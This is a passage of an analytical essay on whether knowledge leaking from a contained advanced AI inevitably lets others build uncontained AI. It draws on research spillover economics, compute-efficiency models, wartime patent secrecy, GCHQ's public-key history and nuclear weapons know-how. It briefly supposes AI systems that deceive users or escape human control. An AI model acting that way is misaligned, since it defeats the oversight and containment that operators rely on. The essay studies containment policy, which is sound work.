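# Whether the outputs of a contained advanced AI inevitably spread the ability to build uncontained ones

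## The question and the argument for inevitability

In AI safety, a contained AI is a system kept inside a secured setting so that outsiders can neither copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) nor use it directly, while its operators let selected results out. If an advanced AI might deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, containment appeals to its operators because they can restrict access to the system and still collect what it produces.

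Suppose such a system exists and the security works. Nobody steals the weights, and no outsider queries it. Its operators use it to design computer chips, look for better algorithms and do science. Then the chips go on sale, the algorithms end up in software, and the results appear in journals. An output is anything that leaves the container, including a design, an algorithm, a proof, a dataset, a product or a written answer.

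Some outputs may help other people build powerful AI systems, which they may not contain. The barrier to building an AI of a given capability is the money, computing power, knowledge and skill required. A faster chip lowers the barrier by making computation cheaper, and a better training algorithm lowers it by reducing the computation needed for the same AI. A new antibiotic probably doesn't change it. The spread of this ability therefore depends heavily on which outputs leave, who gets them and how soon, and people who call it inevitable are making a claim about all three.

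### Why sealing the system does not seal its results

A result is harder to contain than the computer that produced it, because it is useful only when somebody acts on it, and other people can watch. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave an early statement of this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He argued that no legal protection gives an owner full control of information, since using it productively is "bound to reveal it, at least in part", and employees take it with them when they change jobs. In his example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. An inventor who hears of this and starts testing chemically related metals is already using the discovery, even without handling the original metal. Similarly, a firm that learns which type of algorithm cut a competitor's training costs knows where to focus its own research.

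In economics, a spillover is knowledge that one organisation produces and another benefits from without paying for it. If a gardener works out which tomatoes survive the local frost, a neighbour can find out by looking over the fence, but has to wait until next spring to plant them. That delay is the leak lag, the time between someone obtaining a result and outsiders being able to use it.

Arrow wrote "in part", and the operator has some control over how large that part is. A company willing to give up income can reveal less, for instance by installing its new chips only in its own data centres, or by running a new algorithm behind a product without describing it. Total secrecy would defeat the purpose of having the AI, but the company has many options between that and open publication.

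The length of the lag depends heavily on what sort of knowledge is leaking. Codified knowledge can be written down and copied, like a recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill that people hold and pass on through practice and contact. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote of things "that we know but cannot tell". He could ride a bicycle, for example, but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. He also wrote that a medical student can learn the symptoms of every disease from a textbook but cannot use that knowledge until she has practised at the bedside.

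*The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) described knowledge as changing between tacit and codified forms as it spreads, and argued that new technologies had generally made it cheaper to codify. A contained AI would also codify some knowledge, since a proof or a program is written down from the start. But Polanyi also held that nobody can understand an explicit statement without some tacit knowledge, so even a complete written method may be of little use to a reader who lacks the background.

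Complete knowledge is sometimes not enough either, because building something can also require a scarce physical input, called a chokepoint. For AI, the usual candidate is the advanced chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to build AI far smarter than people. They think inspectors could verify such a halt because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier developers need thousands of them.

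A rival can also reach a result that never leaked, through parallel invention, in which two groups arrive at the same result independently. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists familiar cases, including the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted nearly simultaneous patent applications. Parallel invention limits what secrecy can achieve, because rivals may reach the same result anyway. It also makes blame hard to assign when a rival's AI improves, because the contained AI's outputs may have had nothing to do with it.

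### What an outsider gains from a result

An output can show outsiders that something is possible, show them how to do it, or give them a working part.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, drew a similar distinction between an "idea hazard", where a general idea is enough to create a risk, and a "data hazard", where the risk lies in specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He noted that merely demonstrating that something can be done, such as building a nuclear bomb, may make others more likely to succeed in repeating it. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, takes the announcement of a powerful new AI model as a sign that many similar ones are close behind. His example is o1, a "reasoning model" that OpenAI previewed four months before the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it in January 2025. Because four months is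 so short, DeepSeek may already have been well on its way when o1 was previewed. If so, parallel invention partly explains the match, and the demonstration contributed less than it seems.

Buyers can use a finished chip, a ready-made program or a dataset without understanding how it was made, so they don't need the maker's tacit knowledge. A published algorithm or a chip blueprint also reveals the method.

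Operators can decline to publish a method and can choose who may buy a part, but they can hardly sell a remarkable product without revealing that it is possible. Bostrom adds that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is worth having. A famous containment project would therefore draw attention to whatever it contained.

### The argument in four premises

The case for inevitability is scattered over several texts, and the writers behind it were mostly discussing something other than the outputs of a contained AI. What follows is therefore a reconstruction:

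1. Useful results must leave the container, because otherwise the AI benefits nobody outside it.
2. What leaves reaches rivals.
3. What reaches rivals lowers the barrier to building AI.
4. Nothing offsets the fall.

If all of this holds, the outputs of a contained AI eventually let others build uncontained ones. The barrier to building them also has to fall far enough. If an output cuts the cost of building a dangerous AI from $20 billion to $10 billion, hardly anyone new can afford it, so the barrier has to keep falling.

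Arrow supports the claims that results get out and that they reach rivals, with the qualification already mentioned. The bluntest source for the remaining claims is *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at a human level across all kinds of thinking.) He wrote that two years after the leading actor has the capability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it. His reason is that GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, "are everywhere, and knowledge of algorithms is constantly being improved and published". Weaker and weaker actors, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, can therefore build AGI. If the powerful actors all hold back, that "just delays this time limit", unless progress in hardware and software halts completely worldwide. The passage therefore supports the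 claims that the barrier to building AGI keeps falling and that nothing offsets this, except such a halt.

Yudkowsky gives no calculation for the two-year figure, and elsewhere in the same essay the next developer catches up after six months, a year, or three years. Even if he is right that a contained AI fails to prevent uncontained ones, it does not follow that its outputs helped anyone build them. His five other actors catch up because hardware and algorithms improve everywhere, and they would do so even if the leader had released nothing. He similarly argues that using AI only for a safe task does not stop a competitor from building a dangerous AI six months later.

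Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a more general claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He suggests that even a technology nobody prioritises will arrive once general advances in instruments and understanding have made it so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". This bears on the barrier because an AI that does science continuously is a very good source of such advances.

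Bostrom notes that the conjecture would be false if some possible capability were too difficult to reach even with indefinitely long effort, or if it depended on a technology that people could develop but never do. He gives no dates, and he says that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. The conjecture also does not specify how many actors obtain the capability, so a world in which one government builds a powerful AI and keeps it contained for ever would satisfy it. He holds that the capabilities people eventually attain do not depend on the short-term path of research. On his view, then, the contained AI can change only the date at which others learn to build such systems, though that date may matter a great deal if defences take years to prepare.

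The word "inevitable" comes from *Containment for AI* (2024), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. He writes that AI will follow the hand axe, the printing press and the internal combustion engine, because every foundational technology "will become cheaper and easier to use" and will spread. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after inventing the first practical one, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion combustion engines. By containment, Suleyman means laws, treaties, technical safety work and changes in company culture that keep societies in control of the technology, rather than a sealed box.

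These examples do show barriers falling, but a technology is called "foundational" partly because it has spread, so the list was unlikely to include a counterexample. The two speeds also differ too much to give a timetable for AI. Suleyman does consider nuclear weapons, but calls them "at best a very partial and uneasy exception". He also rejects the idea that nothing can offset the spread. His essay calls for a programme broad enough to check proliferation and deal with its consequences, though he expects this to be very hard.

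The fourth premise therefore looks like the weakest. Even people at MIRI think an offset is possible. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits AI training above a set amount of computation and bans any group of more than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Because better algorithms would keep making AIs more capable even under the cap, the coalition would also restrict research on algorithms. A contained AI that kept releasing better training algorithms would be producing the kind of knowledge this restriction is meant to stop. They judge the scheme technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, so on their account the spread is avoidable, but they admit that the political will does not exist.

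### A model of cost and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a small model of how the barrier falls. An actor invests *i* dollars in training an AI. The price performance of hardware, written $f_h$, turns the money into a number *b* of computing operations. Algorithmic efficiency, $f_a$, turns those operations into performance *p*, which is something directly measurable, such as the AI's error on a test set. So $b = f_h(i)$ and $p = f_a(b)$, which together give

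$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

A contained AI can raise $f_h$ by designing chips and $f_a$ by developing training algorithms. Its biology research raises neither function unless someone later finds a use for it in chips or algorithms.

If $f_c$, the function that combines the two steps, improves from one year to the next, then $f_c^{t+1}(i) > f_c^{t}(i)$ for every budget *i*. This inequality is the performance effect, in which the same money buys a more capable AI. The access effect also follows, provided that performance rises smoothly with spending. If *I* is the smallest sum that buys performance $p^*$ this year, then next year *I* buys more than $p^*$. Some smaller sum then buys exactly $p^*$, so more actors can afford it. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had introduced both effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* and proved them in much the same way, with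 training data in place of money.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with three actors: a large investor who pushes the frontier, a secondary actor such as a small AI company, and an actor with little computing power, such as an academic group. Their diagram has no numbers, so the ones used here are invented. The three actors spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on a training run, and efficiency improves tenfold each period. A dangerous "Capability X" costs $500 million to reach at the start. The last three columns show what each actor's AI would have cost at the start.

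| Period | Cost of Capability X | Large investor ($100m) | Secondary actor ($10m) | Small actor ($1m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500m | $100m | $10m | $1m |
| 1 | $50m | $1bn (has X) | $100m | $10m |
| 2 | $5m | $10bn (has X) | $1bn (has X) | $100m |
| 3 | $0.5m | $100bn (has X) | $10bn (has X) | $1bn (has X) |

By period 3 everyone has X, although nobody has increased their budget. The large investor was the only one with X for one period, and its AI is still worth a hundred times the small actor's by this measure. A follower waits longer the further its budget falls short of the starting cost and the more slowly efficiency improves. Efficiency can improve very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

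The simple version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets every efficiency improvement, and that actors have only the AIs they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. The second is crucial for a contained AI, because it means that outputs reach rivals immediately (a leak lag of zero). That was already doubtful in 2023. Frontier developers had become reluctant to publish, so algorithmic advances spread only "through leaks or parallel innovation", mostly when employees moved between companies.

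It seems better, then, to draw two curves for a contained AI, a private one for its operator and a public one for everyone else. New chips and algorithms raise the private curve immediately, but they raise the public curve later and probably by less, depending on what the operator releases. Even the public curve slightly overstates what followers can do. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very large training run is a hard engineering problem that requires talented researchers, so an actor with enough money may still lack the tacit knowledge.

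### Cheap capabilities and moving leaders

In the table, the small actor gets Capability X without narrowing the gap with the large investor. A follower can stay permanently behind a moving leader and still eventually pass any fixed level the leader once reached.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the two "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept dropping. Inspectors would have started by monitoring large stocks of uranium and ended up monitoring anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. She thinks AI is like this imaginary uranium. Export controls on chips can reduce the number of players who build the largest computing clusters, but they cannot stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. She would rather treat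 the time before a capability becomes cheap as an "adaptation buffer" and use it to build defences. Her argument concerns misuse by people, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

Estimates of that interval depend on which gap is measured. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most, because anyone can download and run open-weight models and frontier developers sell wide access to their own systems. A contained AI offers outsiders neither its weights nor access, so that estimate does not apply to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate assumes the leader has stopped. If the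 leader continues with a contained AI, perhaps nobody would ever catch up, but the Chinese company would still reach the level where the leader would have paused in around six months, or sooner if the leader's outputs help.

A leader can also lose its advantage when performance nears its maximum, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then efficiency gains have done little for the leaders but have let everyone else reach the same accuracy. Pilz and colleagues weigh this effect against the leaders' growing budgets. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. A leader with a better AI can also use its head start for defence, for example by finding security holes before weaker systems can exploit them. They doubt that this works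 everywhere, and in biology an attacker with a somewhat weaker AI may well have the advantage.

Bostrom raised a further difficulty in writing about military research. The rate of leakage might depend on the size of the technological gap, so that a country cannot keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. Inventing faster would then gain the leader nothing, and both sides would reach more destructive weapons sooner. If contained AI works the same way, each new generation of chips and algorithms inside the container raises the level outside by about as much, one generation later. Bostrom also allowed that the leader might make discoveries steadily enough to stay a few steps ahead despite the leaks. He had no measurements to decide between the two cases, but some exist for ordinary companies, which also try to keep their research from rivals.

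## How fast industrial research reaches rivals

A company with a new invention wants to sell it without teaching its competitors to make it. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield reported how quickly information about new technology reached the rivals of 100 American firms, which he said nobody had studied systematically. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally had the details of how it worked within about a year. The second period can be shorter because it presumably starts later, once there is something to describe.

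Rivals usually know that a three-year project exists by its halfway point. The operator of a contained AI can probably expect the same for any large programme that involves suppliers, customers and staff who live off site.

The main weakness of these figures is that a firm rarely sees when a competitor learns something. It notices a leak when a competing product appears, but it may never hear of leaks that led to no product, and it may blame a leak for something the competitor worked out alone. The figures are also averages from the 1980s, and they measure how long rivals took to get the information, which is much less than the time they needed to use it.

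### From hearing of a product to selling a copy

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner had already measured the work that remains for an imitator in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). Mansfield later summarised the study in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. It compared the cost and time of inventing 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast with the cost and time of legally copying them. On average, copying cost about 65% as much as inventing and took about 70% as long.

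Copying times varied a lot. For about half the products, copying took either less than 40% of the time the original took or more time than the original. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, often because long experience with similar products had given the inventor know-how that no patent reveals. Because 14 of the 48 products had no imitator yet, the researchers relied on the inventing firms' estimates for those.

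Their clock started when the imitator began its own research and stopped when its product went on sale. It left out the time the imitator took to hear of the product, which is what the 1985 survey measured. Combining the two gives a rough idea of the whole delay. Suppose a product takes 36 months to go from the first research to launch:

| What prompts the rival to start | Start | Length of its project | Its launch |
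|---|---|---|---|
| It hears of the decision, and details follow quickly | Month 15 | 25 months | 4 months after the inventor |
| It hears of the decision but gets no details | Month 15 | 36 months | 15 months after the inventor |
| It waits until details leak, a year after launch | Month 48 | 25 months | 37 months after the inventor |

These figures come from multiplying averages from different samples, so the exact months are unreliable. But they show that the same leaks can leave a rival anywhere from a few months to about three years behind. The slowest case roughly fits another finding from the 1981 study, that imitators had copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction.

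The 70% figure also comes from firms whose researchers worked at about the same speed. Suppose a contained AI does in six months what would take people three years. A rival without such an AI would need closer to 70% of three years, or about two years, to copy the result, rather than 70% of six months. By then the contained AI could have finished four more projects of the same size. This helps the leader only with results that outsiders have to rebuild, because anyone who obtains a finished program can run it the same day.

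Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) measured a different delay in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, the most common interval between a piece of research and the later works that cite it. Between firms, the lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. It was about three years where universities were involved. One interpretation is that journals spread knowledge faster than patents do.

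These lags are longer than the ones in the 1985 survey because a citation appears only after somebody has found the work, done research that builds on it and published the results. An engineer who reads a competitor's paper and changes a production line three months later may never cite it. A citation also doesn't show that the citing firm could reproduce the result, since people often cite work they have only read about. If a contained AI's algorithm is published, three or four years is a poor estimate of how long a rival takes to learn of it, though it may be a fair estimate of how long the next published advance takes to appear.

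Adoption by a whole industry is even slower. According to Mansfield, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to start using a sample of important new techniques. That figure depends on the slowest firm, but the speed of the fastest firm matters more to somebody worried about a single reckless AI developer.

The delays may also have changed over time. About 75% of the technology that multinational companies transferred to their foreign subsidiaries in developed countries in 1969–78 was less than five years old, compared with about 27% in the 1960s.

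### How the knowledge gets out

Research reaches rivals most obviously through employees, as Arrow pointed out. Waymo, the self-driving car company that began inside Google, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that an engineer had taken its trade secrets to a startup that Uber then bought. They settled in February 2018, five days into the trial.

Engineers also share know-how across firms without changing jobs. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Ten routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors, and some trained a competitor's workers for free. Typically, an engineer with a problem would phone someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer would help if the information was useful but not vital to his own firm, and if the caller seemed likely to return the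 favour. The exception, Quanex, allowed no plant visits and said it had nothing to learn from the others. Von Hippel had added it because other firms told him it behaved differently.

Eleven firms in one industry can't show how common this is. In pilot interviews in other industries, he found that trading was widespread among aerospace firms but rare or absent among companies that fabricate powdered metals. The minimills could also keep a secret when they wanted to. For several years, one of them kept its method of rolling a particular steel shape secret and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make. It lost the advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

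Suppliers are harder to keep out than competitors. The people who sold and repaired minimill equipment were expert at spotting modifications and quickly spread the news around the industry. Fadeev argues that most knowledge moves through business relationships of this kind, but that firms have a lot of control over it because they choose which suppliers and customers to tell. His example is an IBM patent with 218 citations, 94% of which came from one company, Amkor Technology, so the citation count makes the idea seem more widely spread than it was. A contained AI's operator would have similar partners, because somebody has to manufacture the chips the AI designs.

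A competitor can also buy the product and take it apart. This works well for drugs, where Mansfield notes that the composition was often quick and relatively cheap to determine. Patents therefore matter more for drugs. They raised the cost of copying by about 30% there, compared with about 7% in electronics and machinery. Some electronics firms sealed their circuits in epoxy resin to make copying harder.

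A patent gives legal protection, but it also publishes a description of the invention. Two of the unpatented products in the 1981 study would have been cheaper and quicker to copy if patented, because the patent would have disclosed information that the firm had kept secret. The protection is also often weak. Firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, but by four years or more for about 15%.

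Taking a product apart reveals much less about how a company made it. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, point out that new processes tend to be less visible than new products, which makes secrecy a more attractive way to protect them. A training algorithm is a process, and outsiders normally see at most the AI it produced. If the AI is contained, they don't see even that. The one-year average in the 1985 survey covers products and processes together, so it probably understates how long rivals would take to learn about an algorithm that the operator uses only in its own data centres. It is a better estimate for a chip that anyone can buy and examine.

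### What a rival needs in order to use a leak

A company, like Polanyi's reader, can't use written knowledge without some background. A company with no chemists could receive a competitor's entire laboratory archive and not know which parts were useful. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave the standard name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, so a firm builds it as a by-product of doing its own research.

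Mansfield describes research as a "window" on what others are doing. Firms that spend heavily on research tend to quickly adopt technology that others developed, and countries that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making its new products quickly, even those invented abroad. These are only correlations, and firms with large research budgets may be quick for other reasons, such as having more money. But absorbing outside technology does seem to be a separate skill from inventing. Mansfield found in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* that Japanese firms tended to develop new products and processes faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when the technology came from outside the firm.

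Even a competent rival needs time to copy an innovation. Scherer (2015) notes that imitators have to recognise that it is worth copying and then do their own development work. Developing a new airliner may take an imitator as much time and money as it took the first company. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) cite earlier work on the advantages of lead time and learning curves, in which a producer's costs fall as it gains experience. A newcomer with the same blueprints starts without that experience.

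Even when inventors gave their knowledge away, the technology sometimes took decades to spread. Bessen and Nuvolari's *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* studies three nineteenth-century episodes in which inventors shared improvements with their competitors. Firms with the new technology kept earning high profits for a decade or more because the old technology stayed in use alongside it. This was often because few people had the practical skill to build, install, operate and maintain the new machines. Firms that had already paid for old equipment also had less reason to switch. The leak lag for the knowledge was close to zero, but the capability did not become widely available as a result.

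Bostrom worries that a larger technological gap might cause faster leakage. A larger gap does give rivals more to gain from spying, but a rival that is far behind can use less of what it gets, and it would have little to trade in a network like the minimill engineers'. The outputs of a contained AI would therefore help the developers just behind the leader first. Small actors would probably benefit much later, when someone had turned the knowledge into a product they could buy or download.

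### Why a large spillover need not be a fast one

Economists have often measured the value of spillovers by comparing the private return on research, which goes to the firm that paid for it, with the social return, which also counts the benefit to everybody else. For 17 industrial innovations, most of them fairly ordinary, Mansfield and his colleagues found a median private return of 25% and a median social return of 56%. The National Science Foundation then commissioned two further studies of 20 innovations each. One found private and social returns of 36% and 70%, and the other found 24% and 99%.

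Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) reached similar numbers by a different method in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. They used data on American companies from 1981 to 2001 to separate two effects of a firm's research on other firms. The research helps firms that work on similar technologies, because they can learn from it, and hurts firms that sell in the same markets, because they lose customers. The learning effect was much larger. They estimated the social return at about 55% and the private return at about 21%.

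So roughly half or more of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for the research. This supports the claim that outputs help outsiders, but it doesn't show how quickly. A larger benefit that arrives later can have the same annual return as a smaller one that arrives sooner. For example, a $100 investment has an annual return of 10% whether it yields $110 after one year or $121 after two.

The social return also includes benefits that don't spread knowledge. If a company finds a cheaper way to make detergent and lowers its price, its customers are better off without learning how to make it. The same goes for any drugs a contained AI discovers.

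### Inventions under wartime secrecy orders

It is hard to tell what effect secrecy has, because companies choose what to keep secret and may hide the inventions that rivals would have struggled to copy anyway. In the Second World War, however, the US Patent Office imposed secrecy on inventors. From 1940 it could order an applicant not to disclose an invention, with a penalty of up to two years in prison, and it withheld the patent for as long as the order lasted. It issued about 11,200 such orders, covering roughly one application in 25, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all the orders still in force on 30 November 1945.

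Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this cancellation as a natural experiment. Most orders ended on the same day, so an invention from 1940 had generally stayed secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications from archives and compared them with other patents of the same class and filing year, including about 13,000 that officials had considered for secrecy but did not restrict. He excluded the atomic bomb project's patents, which stayed secret after the war.

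Secrecy slowed later inventors. After Gross adjusted for differences between patent classes and years, he found that later patents from firms with no wartime research contract were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940. He found no such effect for the government's research contractors. This may be because contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers.

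The loss showed up among patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions, rather than a forgotten line of research. Secrecy had added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent for the earliest applications, so later work was delayed by a similar amount.

He also tested whether the secrecy had worked. He collected 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents and traced them through other patents and the books Google has scanned. Until 1945, stems from secret patents had spread no more than stems from other patents. In 1945 their use jumped. The chemical company Du Pont listed almost no terms from secret patents in its 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

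This is good evidence that the orders kept the inventions out of public view, but much weaker evidence that they kept them from foreign governments, which could have stolen a document without its vocabulary appearing in a book. Other wartime security rules were also in force. The secrecy had a drawback for the side that imposed it, because firms that received many orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. Even so, a government held back thousands of inventions across ordinary industry for several years, until it decided to release them.

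### A secret that outsiders found for themselves

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, kept a much more valuable invention, public-key cryptography, secret for much longer. Until the 1970s, everyone assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages, so armed forces had to distribute huge quantities of keys. Public-key cryptography removes this need because the recipient can publish an encryption key and keep only the decryption key private. Most internet security now depends on this method.

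In *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis described how he and two colleagues discovered encryption that needs no shared secret. He had thought it obviously impossible, so he had no reason to look for it. Then he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report, by an unknown author, which proposed that the recipient of a phone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the callers had never shared a secret. Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and once he had asked the question, he proved in a few minutes that it was possible in principle. He wrote up the proof in January 1970.

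A practical method took almost four more years. In Cocks (1973), *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, the recipient picks two large prime numbers, $P$ and $Q$, and announces only their product, $N = PQ$. The sender turns a message $M$ into

$$C = M^N \bmod N,$$

which is the remainder after dividing $M^N$ by $N$. To undo this, the recipient finds a number $P'$ for which $PP' \equiv 1 \pmod{Q-1}$, and then $C^{P'}$ leaves the same remainder as $M$ on division by $Q$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the remainder on division by $P$, and the two remainders together determine $M$. With $P = 5$ and $Q = 7$, for example, the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient calculates that $18^5$ leaves 2 on division by 7 and that $18^3$ leaves 2 on division by 5, so the message was 2. An eavesdropper who knows only $N$ would have to split it into its prime factors. That is easy for 35 but extremely hard when the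 primes have hundreds of digits.

Outsiders later published the same ideas:

| Step | GCHQ's internal report | Outsiders' version |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 (Ellis) | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) |
| A method based on prime factors | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) |
| A simple way to agree a key in public | August 1976 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) |

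The outsiders' version of the prime-number method, called RSA, lets the recipient choose the exponent freely. Cocks always used $N$ as the exponent, so his scheme is a special case of RSA. The third row understates GCHQ's lead, because Ellis says Williamson wrote up his idea long after having it.

There is no sign that the outsiders had help from a leak. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* states that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. In a mailing-list message about Ellis's account of that work, *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (1997) mentioned having heard "spook-types" use the term "non-secret encryption". Some of the vocabulary had evidently got out before the disclosure.

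GCHQ therefore kept its secret for almost 28 years, but it lost its lead much sooner because others independently invented the basic idea less than six and a half years after GCHQ did, and the prime-number method less than three and a half years after.

Publication also seems to have sped up the next step. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from knowing that public-key cryptography was possible to having a workable method based on prime factors. Outsiders took ten months to make the same step, perhaps because anyone could work on the problem once Diffie and Hellman had described it. Ellis admits that outsiders also found something his colleagues had not anticipated, a scheme by Merkle and Hellman based on a different mathematical problem, although it turned out to be weak. This is one case, and the two groups did not start with the same knowledge, but it suggests that a general idea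 alone, Bostrom's "idea hazard", can help outsiders a lot.

These dates don't establish a general rate of rediscovery. People know about this secret because outsiders found the same thing and GCHQ eventually disclosed its own work. If an agency invented something in 1970 that nobody else has found since, it may still be keeping it secret. GCHQ's mathematicians were also probably not much better than the best ones outside, whereas an advanced AI might find results that people would take decades to reach. Outsiders with good AI systems of their own would need less time.

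Rediscovery was enough in this case because public-key cryptography needs no scarce materials. Anyone who understands the method can program an ordinary computer to use it.

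## Nuclear weapons: published physics and unpublished skill

Unlike an encryption method, a nuclear weapon requires scarce fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It also requires people who can turn that material into a working device. The physics is much easier to get. The US government published a fairly detailed history of its bomb project in 1945, and by the late 1980s so much was in print that an illustrated coffee-table book covered the design of hydrogen bombs.

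Yet only nine states had nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, more than eighty years after the first test, according to *World nuclear forces* by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Governments have tried to build the bomb from very different starting points. Some had stolen documents, some had experienced people, and one American laboratory had a ready supply of fissile material. Comparing these efforts gives a rough idea of how much each advantage helped.

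### What the designers could not write down

In 1995 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argued that documents alone are not enough to design and build a nuclear bomb, because the work also takes a lot of tacit knowledge. Their article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, starts with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs.

In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing the bomb. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought the rest would be easy once somebody had produced the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up in autumn 1942, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three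 years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site. But many tasks the physicists had considered practical details also turned out to be research problems. They had expected to buy one major component from the army or navy but ended up designing most of it themselves. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from full-scale reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied. They had to abandon one of their designs, and Oppenheimer had to be talked out of resigning. The alternative relied on a branch of physics that few of them knew well. Their work on it was too formal and mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluids, gave them simple, intuitive ways to think about it.

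This shows that nuclear physics alone was not enough, but the missing knowledge may still have been codified, perhaps in textbooks on metallurgy and engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that historians had not studied this possibility closely, so their case rests largely on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories.

By the late 1980s the American designers had some of the world's fastest computers and simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they told the interviewers that these programs accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the measured yield, the energy of the explosion, came within 25% of it. For the rest, they relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. One designer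 had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and given up because it was "too dynamic".

New designers learned judgement by working next to senior ones, who criticised their proposals. A recruit with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy. The factories also depended on designers to decide whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each type of weapon.

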